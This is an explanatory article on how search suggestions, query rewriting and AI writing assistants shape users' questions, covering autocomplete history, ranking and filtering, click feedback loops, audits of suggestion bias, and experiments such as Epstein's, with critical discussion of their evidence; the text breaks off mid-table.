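# How search suggestions, query rewriting and AI writing assistants shape the questions people ask

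## What does it mean for a tool to shape a question?

Search engines and AI assistants help word the questions people ask them. They suggest queries while someone is still typing, replace a question with other questions before searching, and propose the next words of an email or essay. Over two decades, these functions have spread from experimental search pages to email programs and chatbots. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether these functions change what people ask, write and believe.

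Suppose a doctor prescribes atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to a woman who is not sure she wants it. She types the drug's name into a search engine, which suggests adding "side effects", "dosage", "20 mg" or "and grapefruit". She clicks on "side effects" and spends fifteen minutes reading about muscle pain. She was also unsure how likely a heart attack is without the drug and how much the drug lowers that risk, but none of the suggestions covered these questions, and she never searches for them.

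The list may have changed her question, or she may have had side effects in mind all along and clicked only to save some typing. Someone watching over her shoulder couldn't tell which.

### The stages of a decision

Her decision has four stages. In the first, question framing, she decides what to ask and how to word it. She then gathers options and evidence by opening pages and reading them. Next she judges what she has found, and finally she chooses to take the tablets, leave them or ring the doctor. Real decisions loop back to earlier stages (a page on muscle pain may well send her to a new search), but the order still matters because she can weigh only the evidence she has found, and she mostly finds what she asked for.

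Designers of search systems have tended to assume that users frame their questions before they use the system. According to Elsweiler's *From Tool to Teacher* (2026), most such systems also assume that users know what they are looking for, can put it into a query, and will recognise relevant and credible information when they see it. He grants that these assumptions may hold for someone who wants the nearest café, but argues that they fail in complex or high-stakes matters, such as health decisions. The woman with the prescription doesn't fit even the first assumption, because she has a worry that she has yet to turn into a question.

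### Three tools and where they act

A search suggestion, which engineers usually call autocomplete, is a complete query that a search engine offers while the user is still typing. It acts in the middle of question framing. The user sees it and can ignore it. What she doesn't get is a reason: Elsweiler notes that suggestions can guide people, novices especially, towards a way of wording their query, but come without explanation or feedback. (The engine picks them largely from what other people have searched for.)

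In query rewriting, a system replaces the user's question with one or more others before it searches or answers. This happens after the user has pressed Enter and believes the question is settled. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who has previously told ChatGPT that she is vegan and lives in San Francisco. When she asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". She will probably welcome the change, but "vegan" was not in her question, and she may never see restaurants that the longer query misses. Google's *AI features and your website* describes a similar technique called "query fan-out", in which the company's AI search products issue several related searches across subtopics to develop one response.

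When a tool rewrites a query, the user normally isn't asked to accept or refuse the new version, though she may be able to see it. In May 2023, OpenAI let users click into the queries that its model was running through the search engine Bing, but seeing a query is not the same as approving it.

A writing assistant suggests how to continue a text, or revises a draft, while a person writes. The stage it acts on depends on the text. If the woman writes to her doctor to ask about the drug, her text is a question and the assistant acts on the framing. If she writes to her sister to explain why she is inclined to stop, she is working out what she thinks as she writes, and the assistant suggests endings to her sentences while she is judging.

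These tools can shape a question without recommending anything. If a program told her to keep taking the tablets, it would influence her near the end of her decision, and she would know she had received advice and could reject it.

### From Google Suggest to suggested prompts

Google launched Google Suggest on 10 December 2004 in Labs, its site for experiments, so people had to seek it out to get suggestions. A software engineer invented it during the 20% of his working time that Google let him spend on his own projects. Gibbs (2004), in *I've got a suggestion*, said that it made typing easier and let people "learn about things you haven't dreamt of". It was probably not the first automated system of its kind, although Epstein (2017), in *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?*, says it was. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported in 2008 that several other search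 engines already offered drop-down suggestions when Google's appeared.

In August 2008, Google moved Suggest to its homepage. Yen (2008) reported in *Fortune* that the purpose was to help bad spellers and people who have difficulty defining their queries. By 8 September, Google had also added the feature to the Chrome and Firefox browsers and its iPhone application, among other places (Google, 2008). Epstein describes the move to the homepage as a change from "opt-in" to "mandatory". "Default" would be a safer word, but he is right that suggestions now came to people who had never asked for them.

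Email followed ten years later. On 8 May 2018, Lambert (2018), a product manager for Gmail, announced Smart Compose, which suggests complete sentences as the user writes and inserts them when the user presses Tab. At first, users had to enable "experimental access" in their settings. By 26 September, when the feature reached paying customers of Google's office software, it was on by default (Google, *Smart Compose in Gmail now available for G Suite*, 2018).

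Both practices spread to chatbots. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 3 August 2023 introduce example prompts at the start of a new chat, because "a blank page can be intimidating", and suggested replies for continuing a conversation. In October 2024 ChatGPT's website began completing queries as signed-in users typed them, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT on the web moves closer to replacing Google Search* (2024). On 9 October 2026 OpenAI added "composer predictions" to Codex, its tool for programmers. After each answer, a draft of the user's next message may appear in the message box. The user can accept it by pressing Tab, as in Gmail eight years earlier, but still has to send it herself. The feature is a test version for one group of subscribers and is on by default for them.

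Google has also changed its account of what suggestions are for. In its April 2018 post *How Google autocomplete works in Search*, Google insisted on calling them "predictions", because they exist to help people "complete a search they were intending to do" and not to propose new kinds of search. Elsewhere, Google has used the phrase "the query you already had in mind". That description excludes Gibbs's things nobody had dreamt of. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* presented a redesigned search box that "helps you formulate your question" with suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete". Gibbs's idea seems to be back, because a person who needs help formulating a question does not yet have the query in mind.

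### The question she would have asked

Google's 2018 statement is also a claim about the counterfactual question, the one the same person would have asked had she seen no suggestion. If the claim is right, the woman would have typed "atorvastatin side effects" anyway, and the list only saved her some keystrokes (about a quarter of all typing, by Google's estimate). If she would have typed "do I really need atorvastatin", the list changed her question and probably the pages she read.

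When someone clicks a suggested search about side effects, Google's logs record the click but not what she would have asked without the suggestion. The click looks the same whether the suggestion predicted her question or changed it. Asking her afterwards is not much better, since she may sincerely believe she meant to ask about side effects all along. So even a very high click rate on suggestions is not evidence of influence, because excellent predictions and strong steering could both produce it. To claim an effect, a researcher has to estimate what people would have done otherwise and compare that with what they did.

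"Shape" is a neutral word here. Without the suggestion, she might still have borrowed her wording, either from the leaflet in the packet or from a neighbour who once took the same drug. She might also have asked a worse question, too vague to bring up anything useful, in which case the suggestion helped her.

The long-term effects of search suggestions are harder to study, and experiments measure them poorly. A person who has used suggestions for fifteen years may type "side effects" into an empty search box because she learned from earlier ones that this is what people ask about a drug. An experiment that removes the suggestions for an afternoon measures the effect of the current list, but it can't show what she would have asked if she had never seen one.

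### Random assignment and effect size

Researchers usually use a control group to estimate what people would have asked without the tool. Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 people who have all just received a prescription for atorvastatin. She tosses a coin for each person to decide whether they see the four completions or an empty box. Comparing people who click on "side effects" with those who don't would mislead her, because the clickers were probably more worried to begin with. Random assignment avoids this problem because the coin toss is unrelated to anyone's age, schooling or anxiety. The two groups will therefore start out alike except for chance differences, even in ways she has never thought of. The questions typed into the empty box then show, on average, what the other group would have asked without the completions.

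Suppose, using made-up figures, that 30% of the control group search for side effects without suggestions, and 45% of the group shown a list of suggestions do. The list then raised the share by 15 percentage points. By this estimate, most of the people who searched for side effects after seeing the list would have done so anyway, and the researcher cannot tell which of them did so because of the list. The group average therefore doesn't show whether the list affected the woman at the start of this section.

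Chance differences between randomly assigned groups tend to shrink as the groups get larger. With 500 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about six percentage points only one time in twenty, so a 15-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. With 20 people in each group, a 15-point gap would not be unusual.

Shares are easy to compare. Opinions come on scales, and one researcher's seven-point scale is another's hundred-point slider. For this reason many experiments report an effect size d:

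d = (mean of one group − mean of the other group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from their average. If the control group rates its willingness to take the drug at 5.0 out of 7, the group with suggestions rates it at 4.6, and the standard deviation is 1.6, then d is −0.25. The minus sign shows that willingness fell. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of this size means that about 60% of the people who saw suggestions fall below the control group's average, compared with 50% if the suggestions had no effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large effects, and researchers have relied on them since, sometimes too heavily. A small d may matter a lot in a tool that handles billions of searches a day, if the effect also occurs outside the laboratory.

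The first of Epstein's experiments, which he ran shortly before the 2016 American presidential election, shows how much the apparent size of an effect depends on the choice of control. His subjects saw four lists of four search suggestions, two for each party's vice-presidential candidate, and could click on a suggestion or type their own search. The two lists for a candidate were identical except that one contained a negative suggestion, such as "Tim Kaine scandal", where the other had a neutral one. The negative suggestion drew about 40% of the clicks, twice what Epstein would expect by chance and about five times the share of its neutral counterpart.

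That is a large difference, and it came from changing one line. But the experiment compared two lists and never gave anyone an empty search box. It therefore shows that the content of a list affects which item people click, but not how many of them would have typed "scandal" on their own. Epstein published these figures in a short conference summary on his own institute's website. He also argues there that withholding negative suggestions for one candidate could sway voters, which goes well beyond the evidence, since the experiments he describes measured clicks and not votes.

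### Two claims

The first claim to examine is that search suggestions, query rewriting and writing assistants change people's questions, texts and conclusions. Each effect needs its own comparison of what people do with and without the tool. A woman might ask about side effects because a list of search suggestions mentioned them, read for fifteen minutes, and still make the same decision she would have made without the list.

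The second claim concerns the override rate, which is how often people reject or change an AI system's recommendations. Measuring it is one way to check that people remain in charge of the system. Critics say the override rate cannot detect an influence on the question, because that influence comes before there is any recommendation to reject. Suppose an AI system at the woman's clinic recommends a different drug because she is worried about muscle pain, and she agrees. The clinic counts no override, whether or not her worry came from a list of four completions.

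Evidence that suggestions change many questions is not evidence that the override rate misses their influence. People whose questions were steered might later notice what was missing from their reading and overrule the system more often than other people do. The override rate would then reflect the influence, though late.

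## How do these systems choose the words they offer?

Search engines take most of their suggestions from questions other people have asked. Writing assistants build theirs word by word with a language model, a program that estimates which word is likely to come next. A company can adjust either method, and people who use a search engine also change its suggestions without meaning to.

### From typed letters to a ranked list

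When the woman with the prescription types "atorvastatin", the search engine first collects candidates, mostly stored queries that match those letters. It then ranks them by how likely each one is to be the query she is typing. The simplest estimate is a share:

P(query | typed letters) = searches for that query / searches for all queries that begin with those letters

Google also uses the searcher's language, location and past searches, as well as rising interest in a topic. Someone who types "driving test" in California therefore gets different suggestions from someone in Ontario. Few people have typed any particular long query in full, so Google may predict only the last part. For example, hardly anyone searches for "the name of the thing at the front of a ship", but many queries contain "the front of a ship".

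Matching by letters rules out some questions before the ranking starts. Even if many people have asked "do I really need atorvastatin", a system that only completes the typed text will never offer that question to someone who starts with "atorvastatin". But search engines can also suggest alternative wordings, as the Microsoft researchers Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*.

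Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, tested how well past queries predict the next one, using searches that AOL users made in the spring of 2006. He drew suggestions from 3.3 million different queries and checked them against 952 later queries from other users. A list of suggestions scored 1 if the person's actual query came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and 0 if it was missing. After one typed word, the average score was 0.27, so the top suggestion was right at most 27% of the time. A simple system of this kind usually puts a query at the top that the user did not have in mind, though Google has far more data and probably does better.

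### How a filter changes the first question

Suppose a rumour spread last week that atorvastatin causes dementia. The engine gives equal weight to each query's share of searches over the past year and over the past week. The figures are invented.

| Query | Past year | Past week | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| atorvastatin causes dementia | 10,000 (10%) | 2,800 (70%) | 40% |
| atorvastatin side effects | 40,000 (40%) | 600 (15%) | 27.5% |
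| atorvastatin dosage | 30,000 (30%) | 400 (10%) | 20% |
| atorvastatin and grapefruit | 20,000 (20%) | 200 (5%) | 12.5% |

Based on the year's searches alone, the dementia query would come last, but the past week's searches put it first. Google then filters the predictions. It does not allow any about "potentially medically hazardous health claims", and it tries to hold back queries that are unlikely to return reliable content, such as unconfirmed rumours. If the filter removes the dementia query, the woman sees "side effects" first, although most people who typed the drug's name this week asked something else. She can still type the dementia query herself and get results, but she cannot see from the screen that it was removed.

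Google has widened its filters. Tow Center's *Autocompletions on Google and Bing* quotes an earlier version of Google's FAQ that listed pornography, violence, hate speech and copyright infringement. The present policies also cover health claims, suggestions for or against a political party, and disparaging terms next to a person's name. Courts contributed to this change. In 2010, a French appeals court ordered Google to stop suggesting "arnaque" ("scam") after the name of a training company. Google argued that its algorithm had merely picked up a phrase users had searched for, but according to Hiemstra, the court held the company responsible for its own suggestions.

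To build a filter, engineers collect examples of bad queries from the search logs, label them, and train a second program to recognise similar ones. A list of forbidden words would not be enough, because the same word can be harmless in one query and harmful in another. "Heroin" is harmless after "treatment for", but Hazen and colleagues cite it as a harmful completion of "should I try". Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020), in *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, warn that the usual ways of labelling data may overlook suggestions that are problematic only after certain typed words. Staff remove what the program misses, partly in response to users' reports, though users in Information Matters' *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) agreed that the reporting links are hard to find.

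Outsiders rarely learn why a particular suggestion is missing. In June 2016 Search Engine Land looked into why Google did not offer "Crooked Hillary", Donald Trump's nickname for Hillary Clinton. Google denied favouring Clinton and pointed out that it offered nothing for "Lying Ted Cruz" either, but would not explain further.

### Clicks that become counts

When someone clicks a suggestion, the engine runs it as a search, and that search can end up in the log that supplies later suggestions. Hiemstra calls this a "destructive feedback loop".

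Suppose 1,000 people a day type the drug's name, of whom 510 want side effects and 490 want the dosage. On the first day they see no suggestions, and the log records 510 and 490. From the second day the engine puts the previous day's most common query first, and 300 people click it regardless of what they wanted. The other 700 type their own queries and split 357 to 343. The second day's log therefore records 657 searches for side effects and 343 for dosage, though nobody's interests have changed. "Side effects" will keep first place until the share of people who want it falls below about 29%. If 510 people had searched for dosage on the first day and 490 for side effects, "dosage" would have taken first place and kept it in the same way.

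This example assumes that 300 people would click whatever was suggested. If all of them had wanted side effects anyway, each click would have replaced a typed query and the log would look the same as before. The loop distorts the ranking only to the extent that suggestions change what people search for. An engine could give less weight to queries that came from clicks, but people outside the company can't check whether it does.

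Evidence from real searches is thin. Hiemstra cites an estimate by Seth Stephens-Davidowitz that people asked "are Jews evil" about 10% less often in the year after Google stopped suggesting it. The estimate compares two years without a control group, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) describes a case in which publicity strengthened the feedback loop between searches and suggestions. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued Google over suggestions that linked her name to prostitution. Press coverage of the case led more people to search for those phrases and click on them.

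Some people deliberately try to change what autocomplete suggests. Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Game of Missuggestions*, studied promotion companies that manipulate autocomplete to advertise their clients. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reports that firms pay workers to search for chosen terms by hand to push an unwelcome suggestion down. This is easiest for topics few people have searched for, because a small number of planted queries can then outnumber the genuine ones.

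A search engine can make suggestions without learning from past queries. Hiemstra also built suggestions from the clickable text of links on web pages, which searchers cannot change by clicking. After two typed words, these suggestions scored 0.42 on his measure, against 0.35 for those from past queries, but they did worse when the user had typed only a few letters. He admits that people can plant links too. Google Cloud's *Autocomplete for search* lets shops that use Google's commercial search product have suggestions learned from their customers' searches or upload a table of their own.

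### How a language model continues a sentence

A writing assistant has no list of stored sentences to complete. Its language model takes the text so far and gives every word it knows a probability of coming next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so that the probability of a whole continuation is a product:

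P(word 1, word 2, word 3 | text) = P(word 1 | text) × P(word 2 | text, word 1) × P(word 3 | text, word 1, word 2)

Suppose the woman writes to her sister, "I've read about the tablets and I think I should". The model might give "stop" a probability of 0.30, "keep" 0.28 and "ask" 0.15 (these figures are invented), and share the rest among thousands of other words. If the assistant draws a word at random according to these probabilities, about 30 in 100 people who write that sentence will see "stop", and 28 will see "keep". If it always shows the most likely word, all of them will see "stop". A shift of just over one percentage point from "stop" to "keep" would then change everyone's suggestion to "keep", so a bias too small to notice in the model can have a very large effect on what people see.

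The tilt can come from the training data, without anyone at the company intending it. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that came next in a huge collection of text. If people who dislike a drug write about it online more than people who take it without trouble, "stop" will follow sentences like hers more often in that collection, and the model will give that word a higher probability.

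Tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, or on people's ratings of the model's output. If the raters reward caution about medicines, "ask" (as in "ask my doctor") may become more likely than both of the other words. Tuning changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the tuned model.

Developers can also change the suggestions without changing the weights, by adding a hidden instruction that the model receives along with the user's text but the user doesn't see. The model then calculates P(next word | instruction, text) instead of P(next word | text). An instruction to stress the benefits of treatment might raise "keep" from 0.28 to 0.60. The developer can rewrite the instruction in a minute or give different users different ones, and researchers have used such instructions in co-writing experiments to make an assistant argue for one side. A model that produces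 one side of an issue more often than the other, by design or by accident, is called an opinionated model. The woman can't tell from the suggested word which of these causes produced it, or whether her own sentence did. The probabilities would also have been different if she had opened with "My doctor explained why I need the tablets".

### Suggested prompts and follow-up questions

A chatbot can take its suggested questions from a list written by staff, from other users' questions or from a language model. A staff-written list is enough for example prompts on an empty screen, such as those OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2023, but follow-up questions have to fit the conversation. A model can produce them if the developer gives it the conversation so far and has it write the user's next message. OpenAI's composer predictions in Codex look like this kind of suggestion to the user, though the technique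 behind them may be different.

Autocomplete mostly offers questions people have asked before, whereas a model can also propose new ones. Its suggestions also depend on the previous answer. If the chatbot has just told the woman about muscle pain but left out how much the drug lowers her risk of a heart attack, it will most likely suggest more questions about muscle pain. An omission in one answer can therefore carry over into the next question. Google's redesigned search box may have the same problem.

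### What audits have found

Outsiders can't inspect the ranking, but they can type queries and record what comes back, a method researchers call an audit. For example, in *Examining racial stereotypes in YouTube autocomplete suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2025) entered queries about four racial groups and analysed the stereotypes in YouTube's suggestions.

One query usually returns ten suggestions at most, which gives researchers little to analyse. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2019) collected more through recursive querying. Their program submits a query, then submits each suggestion as a new query, repeating this to a chosen depth. In the worked example that accompanies their software, the query "abortion" returns suggestions including "abortion laws 2019", "abortion pill", "abortion statistics" and "abortion movie". Fourteen minutes later, the program is searching for "cast of unplanned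 wedding", apparently because earlier suggestions led to a film called *Unplanned*. According to Haak and Schaer, the method showed that Google produces more suggestions, and more varied ones, than Bing.

Most of the detailed audits concern politicians. For *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions* (2019), Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues collected suggestions for 629 members of the German parliament from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, twice a day for four months in 2017. They sorted 3,040 suggested words by meaning into three groups: politics and economics, personal matters, and places. The share of personal suggestions was 2.4 percentage points lower for men's names than for women's, but they found no significant difference in political suggestions. Gender, age, party and home state together explained only about 6% of the variation in personal suggestions.

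A word that appeared once counted as much in that study as one that stood at the top of the list for months. Haak and Schaer (2021), in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, extended the same collection to 34 months and took frequency and position into account. Their measure was:

DCG = sum over positions i = 1 to 10 of (2^Pᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

Here Pᵢ is the share of suggestions at position i that belong to a topic. People pay less attention to lower suggestions, so the formula divides by a logarithm that gives the first position a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the tenth 0.29. For political topics, men averaged 0.70 and women 0.49. Political suggestions also appeared about one place lower for women.

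In 2021 Haak and Schaer found fewer political suggestions for women than for men, but a year later they found the opposite. Over two days in February 2022 they applied recursive querying to 55 leading German politicians on Google, going eight levels deep and adding each letter of the alphabet to the name to draw out rarer suggestions. They collected 7,919 different suggestions after cleaning, and a larger share of the women's suggestions were political. They think rarer suggestions may simply differ from those at the top. They also write that earlier studies had found fewer political suggestions for women, but only their own 2021 study had.

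The 2022 result is weak. Its p-value is 0.045, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 22. The researchers tested gender, age, party and office against several outcomes, and with that many tests, a few such results will turn up by luck. The gender comparison also did not account for office, although serving ministers drew more political suggestions than others. The 2021 study is a better guide to what a voter sees after typing a name, because it covers far more names over a much longer period and gives the most weight to the top suggestions.

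Suggestions also change with the news. Pradel, Haak and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians*, collected more than 46 million of Google's suggestions for 793 politicians, searching from ten countries in 2019 and 2020. They measured stability by dividing the number of suggestions shared by two successive lists by the number of distinct suggestions across both. Angela Merkel's German lists of 18 January and 1 February 2019 shared seven of eleven suggestions, a score of 0.64. Between 6 and 20 June, after she was seen trembling at a public event, "sick" and "parkinson" appeared, and the score fell to 3/15, or 0.20. Across the whole sample, lists changed more in a politician's own country and slightly more for women. Pradel and colleagues treat these changes as a sign of public interest. That is reasonable for sudden news, but if clicks affect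 the ranking, a suggestion that stays for months may partly reflect the clicks it got from being shown.

Different engines don't necessarily offer independent evidence. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) reports that Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo often suggested similar stereotypes despite their different algorithms. In the parliamentary study, by contrast, only 85 of 10,357 suggestions appeared on all three engines, but Bonart and colleagues had set DuckDuckGo to English and the other two to German, which would reduce the overlap regardless of the engines' algorithms.

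These audits mostly used anonymous requests without a search history, so a real voter may see different suggestions. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) came closer to what voters see by collecting suggestions through participants' own browsers. The results also depend on which starting queries are chosen. *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines* found that American voters want to know about a much broader range of things than such audits had covered.

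An audit of this kind cannot show whether suggestions influenced anyone, because it records what the engine offered to a program, not how people responded. People may ignore a lopsided list, and even a balanced one may divert them from what they came to ask. Bonart and colleagues state that they did not study effects on political opinion. Haak and Schaer cite a 2015 paper by Epstein and Robertson as an estimate that suggestions could change the outcome of national elections, but the experiments in that paper manipulated the order of search results, not suggestions.

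## Do search suggestions change what people search for?

People who click a search suggestion may be saving themselves some typing or swapping their question for a different one. If they click only to save effort, they should do so most when typing is hard, and they should look for the query they had in mind wherever it appears in the list. If suggestions can replace a question, reordering the list or changing its length should change what people search for.

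### When people click

*On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* (Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues, 2014) studied about 1.6 million Bing queries from the first week of February 2014. Many of its findings fit the effort-saving explanation. People were more likely to click a suggestion when the next letter was further away on the keyboard, up to a distance of four keys. They also clicked most often around the rarest combination of letters in the query, probably because they were least sure of the spelling there. Some people even typed the whole query and then clicked the identical suggestion instead of pressing Enter, which cannot change the question.

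Other clicks leave more room for influence. More than half came just after the user had finished a word or typed the space after it. Except for those who had already typed their full query, these users were adding whole words, as the woman with the prescription does when she types "atorvastatin" and accepts "side effects".

The second suggestion in the list drew less than 40% as many clicks as the first. Mitra and colleagues give only such ratios because Microsoft treats the actual click rates as confidential. They could not tell whether the top suggestion got more clicks because it was usually the best guess or because people favour whatever comes first. They also assumed that people submitted the query they had wanted from the start, although they grant that suggestions probably influence what people submit. Because of that assumption, their analysis could not detect cases where a suggestion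 replaced the question a person had meant to ask.

In a more recent analysis, from 2020, the marketing site Backlinko estimated that people click a suggestion in about 23% of searches. Epstein (2023) cites this figure in *America's Digital Shield*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

Click counts miss some of the ways people use suggestions. Scott (2024) reports in *Always Copy the Active Autocomplete Suggestion to the Search Field (58% Don’t)* that when the research company Baymard tested shopping websites, participants often chose a suggestion and then edited it. Mitra and colleagues counted only people who submitted a suggestion unchanged, so they would have missed these edits. Baymard argues that suggestions are valuable on shopping sites because they guide people to better queries and teach them the right terms, not because they speed up typing. Baymard sells this kind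 of advice, but if it is right, shops offer suggestions to change what people type.

### Shuffling the list

An experiment can separate the effect of a suggestion's quality from the effect of its position. Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues ran one in 2014 for *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*. They gave 25 people 14 search tasks, such as finding Machu Picchu's height above sea level, and recorded where participants looked on the screen. In about half the searches, participants saw the search engine's suggestions in their normal order. In the rest, they saw the same suggestions in random order, and none noticed any difference.

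Nearly everyone looked at the suggestions, typically for 1.2 of the roughly six seconds they spent writing a query. When the list was in the search engine's order, they looked at the top suggestion for an average of 0.56 seconds and the bottom one for 0.02 seconds, and shuffling the list barely changed this pattern. They chose the top suggestion in 16.3% of searches when the engine ranked the list and in 16.9% when the order was random.

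When the suggestions were shuffled, people didn't search further down the list or pick the top suggestion less often, as they would have if they were only looking for a query they already had in mind. So some of them probably accepted a query that they would have passed over in the normal list. But each percentage is based on fewer than 30 clicks, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

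Some people also seem to have cared about the quality of the suggestions. Hofmann and colleagues estimate that participants used a suggestion for 29% of their first queries with the normal list and 19% with the shuffled one. Chance could explain that gap (p = 0.075), but it is consistent with some people looking at a poor list and going back to typing. After a shuffled list, people also visited about 17% more pages to finish a task, perhaps because they had accepted worse queries. That is weak evidence, because the researchers tested 14 outcomes and the p-value for this one was 0.04.

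The researchers had set the questions, so someone who accepted an odd suggestion about Machu Picchu still had to find its altitude before moving on. The experiment therefore suggests that the order of search suggestions changes the words people search with, but it could not show whether people would switch to a different question.

### Headlines and the next query

A person's next question may also come from what they have just read. Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025), in *The Power of Framing*, asked 600 Americans to enter a news query, choose one of three headlines and then enter another query, for six rounds. The researchers used a program to convert each query and headline into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let them calculate how similar two texts were. A score of 1 means the highest similarity and 0 means the texts are unrelated.

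They estimated how closely each new query followed the person's previous query (0.728) and the headline she had chosen (0.398). From these two numbers they calculated shares:

previous query: 0.728 / (0.728 + 0.398) = 65%

chosen headline: 0.398 / (0.728 + 0.398) = 35%

Poudel and colleagues conclude that about 35% of the "semantic direction" of the next query reflects the headline's influence. Their calculation splits that direction into two shares that must add up to 100%, so it leaves no share for anything else that shaped the query, such as a story the person remembered from that morning. The figure also doesn't mean that headlines changed 35% of the queries.

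Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart. Suppose the woman searches for news about statins (the group of drugs that includes atorvastatin), picks a headline about muscle pain and then searches for "statin muscle pain". The headline may have given her the idea, or she may have picked it because she was already thinking about muscle pain.

To test whether headlines influenced later searches, Poudel and colleagues paired each follow-up query with a random headline from the experiment and compared these pairs with the real ones. Follow-up queries were closer to the headlines people had chosen, by 0.036 on the similarity scale. The headlines may have influenced the queries, but the difference could also come from the interest that led each person both to choose the headline and to write the query. The woman's search for muscle pain would be closer to her own headline than to one about football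 even if the headline hadn't given her the idea. The comparison shows that headlines and later queries are related, but it can't show that the headlines prompted the queries.

The randomised part of the study is better evidence. Poudel and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see either mainly one type of headline, such as conflict or individual events, or the ordinary top three headlines. Among people shown mainly conflict headlines, the next queries they wrote returned a share of conflict headlines 8.9 percentage points higher than in the control group. The p-value was 0.015, which would miss the usual threshold after correcting for the five headline types they tested. The other types had smaller or inconsistent effects, and the effects did not build up over the six rounds.

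Participants who saw headlines about conflict or political strategy wrote follow-up queries that were less similar to their chosen headline than the control group's were. This does not fit well with the idea that people simply take their next question from what they have read. Perhaps such headlines prompted people to search for something else. The participants also had no need to find anything out, since they were paid $1.20 to keep entering news queries. Someone short of ideas may borrow from a headline more readily than someone worried about her medication.

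### Clicks on negative suggestions

Epstein's first experiment on search suggestions used the "Tim Kaine scandal" lists of 2016 and had 609 participants. The undecided voters among them clicked the negative suggestion 14.8 times as often as its neutral counterpart, a much wider gap than in the group as a whole. His testimony includes a longer paper on this experiment and four later ones.

The gap was so large partly because the neutral word was "office", and few people are very curious about a vice-presidential candidate's office. In the second experiment, with 1,126 participants, Epstein compared "scandal" with several neutral words and varied its position in the list. "Scandal" drew 45% of the clicks, slightly more than before, but only 2.6 times as many as the neutral words, down from more than five times. People clicked it more often when it appeared higher in the list.

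People's existing beliefs also affected their clicks. In the second experiment, liberals chose "scandal" 49% of the time for the Republican, Mike Pence, and 30% for the Democrat, Kaine. Conservatives chose it 24% of the time for Pence and 51% for Kaine. Both groups saw the same lists, so a click on "scandal" partly reflects a suspicion the person already had.

People already have many associations with political names, so in the third experiment Epstein used single words that were about equally common and equally exciting. "Suicide" drew 45% of the clicks, while more pleasant or neutral words averaged 10% each. But it was the only negative word he used, and it may attract attention for reasons that have little to do with how unpleasant it is. The fourth experiment used "execution" and "racism" and varied the length of the list.

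| Suggestions in the list | Clicked the negative one | Clicked any suggestion | Typed their own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% | 25% |
| 8 | 23% | 84% | 16% |

Epstein's figures don't support his conclusion that a search engine has the most control when it shows four suggestions, which he notes is the number Google showed on computers from 2010 until October 2017. If the aim is to get people to click the negative suggestion, two suggestions work best, because 51% of people clicked it in that list, the shortest. He gets four by plotting clicks on the negative suggestion and clicks on any suggestion, each as a percentage of its own maximum, and finding where the lines cross. But the 51% already accounts for people who typed their own search, so the second line isn't needed.

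The last column of the table is more direct evidence on whether suggestions replace people's own words. The share of people who typed their own search fell from 30% with two suggestions to 16% with eight. Epstein treats this trend as small and not significant, but he tested it with only three data points, one for each list length. Each of the 302 participants saw two lists of every length, which gives about 600 responses per row, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The longer lists seem to have led some people to click a suggestion when they would otherwise have typed.

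Epstein's four experiments show which suggestions attract people who have nothing particular to ask, but not whether suggestions make people give up questions of their own. His participants hadn't come to search for anything. He showed them a fixed list of suggestions and asked them to click one or type something else, so many of them probably had no question until they read the list. The woman with the prescription already has a worry, and she might scroll past "scandal" or "suicide".

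### From suggestions to votes

Epstein's fifth experiment depends on an earlier finding about search results. In 2015 he and Ronald Robertson published five experiments, with 4,556 participants in two countries, in which they changed the order of search results about political candidates. When pages favouring one candidate came first, undecided people moved towards that candidate. Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, put the largest shifts at 80%, in some demographic groups. These percentages are increases in the number of supporters:

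shift = (votes after searching − votes before searching) / votes before searching × 100

If 40 of 80 people support a candidate before they search and 56 do afterwards, the shift is 40%, although her share of the vote has risen by only 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%.

In a later laboratory experiment, which Epstein also includes in his testimony, the order of search results had a large effect on people's opinions of two British politicians, David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Among participants whose practice searches had encouraged them to trust the top results, support for Cameron fell from 39% to 14% in a group whose search engine put pages favouring Miliband first. In the control group, it rose from 39% to 41%.

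Epstein, Mohr and Martinez tested search suggestions by asking 661 Americans to choose between two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Participants read a short description of each candidate and said whom they would vote for. Most then saw a search box with one candidate's name in it and four suggestions below. They clicked a suggestion, spent up to 15 minutes with the results and voted again. A comparison group went straight to the results. Epstein's longer paper reports the same design with 340 people.

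| Suggestions shown | Shift among 661 people | Shift among 340 people |
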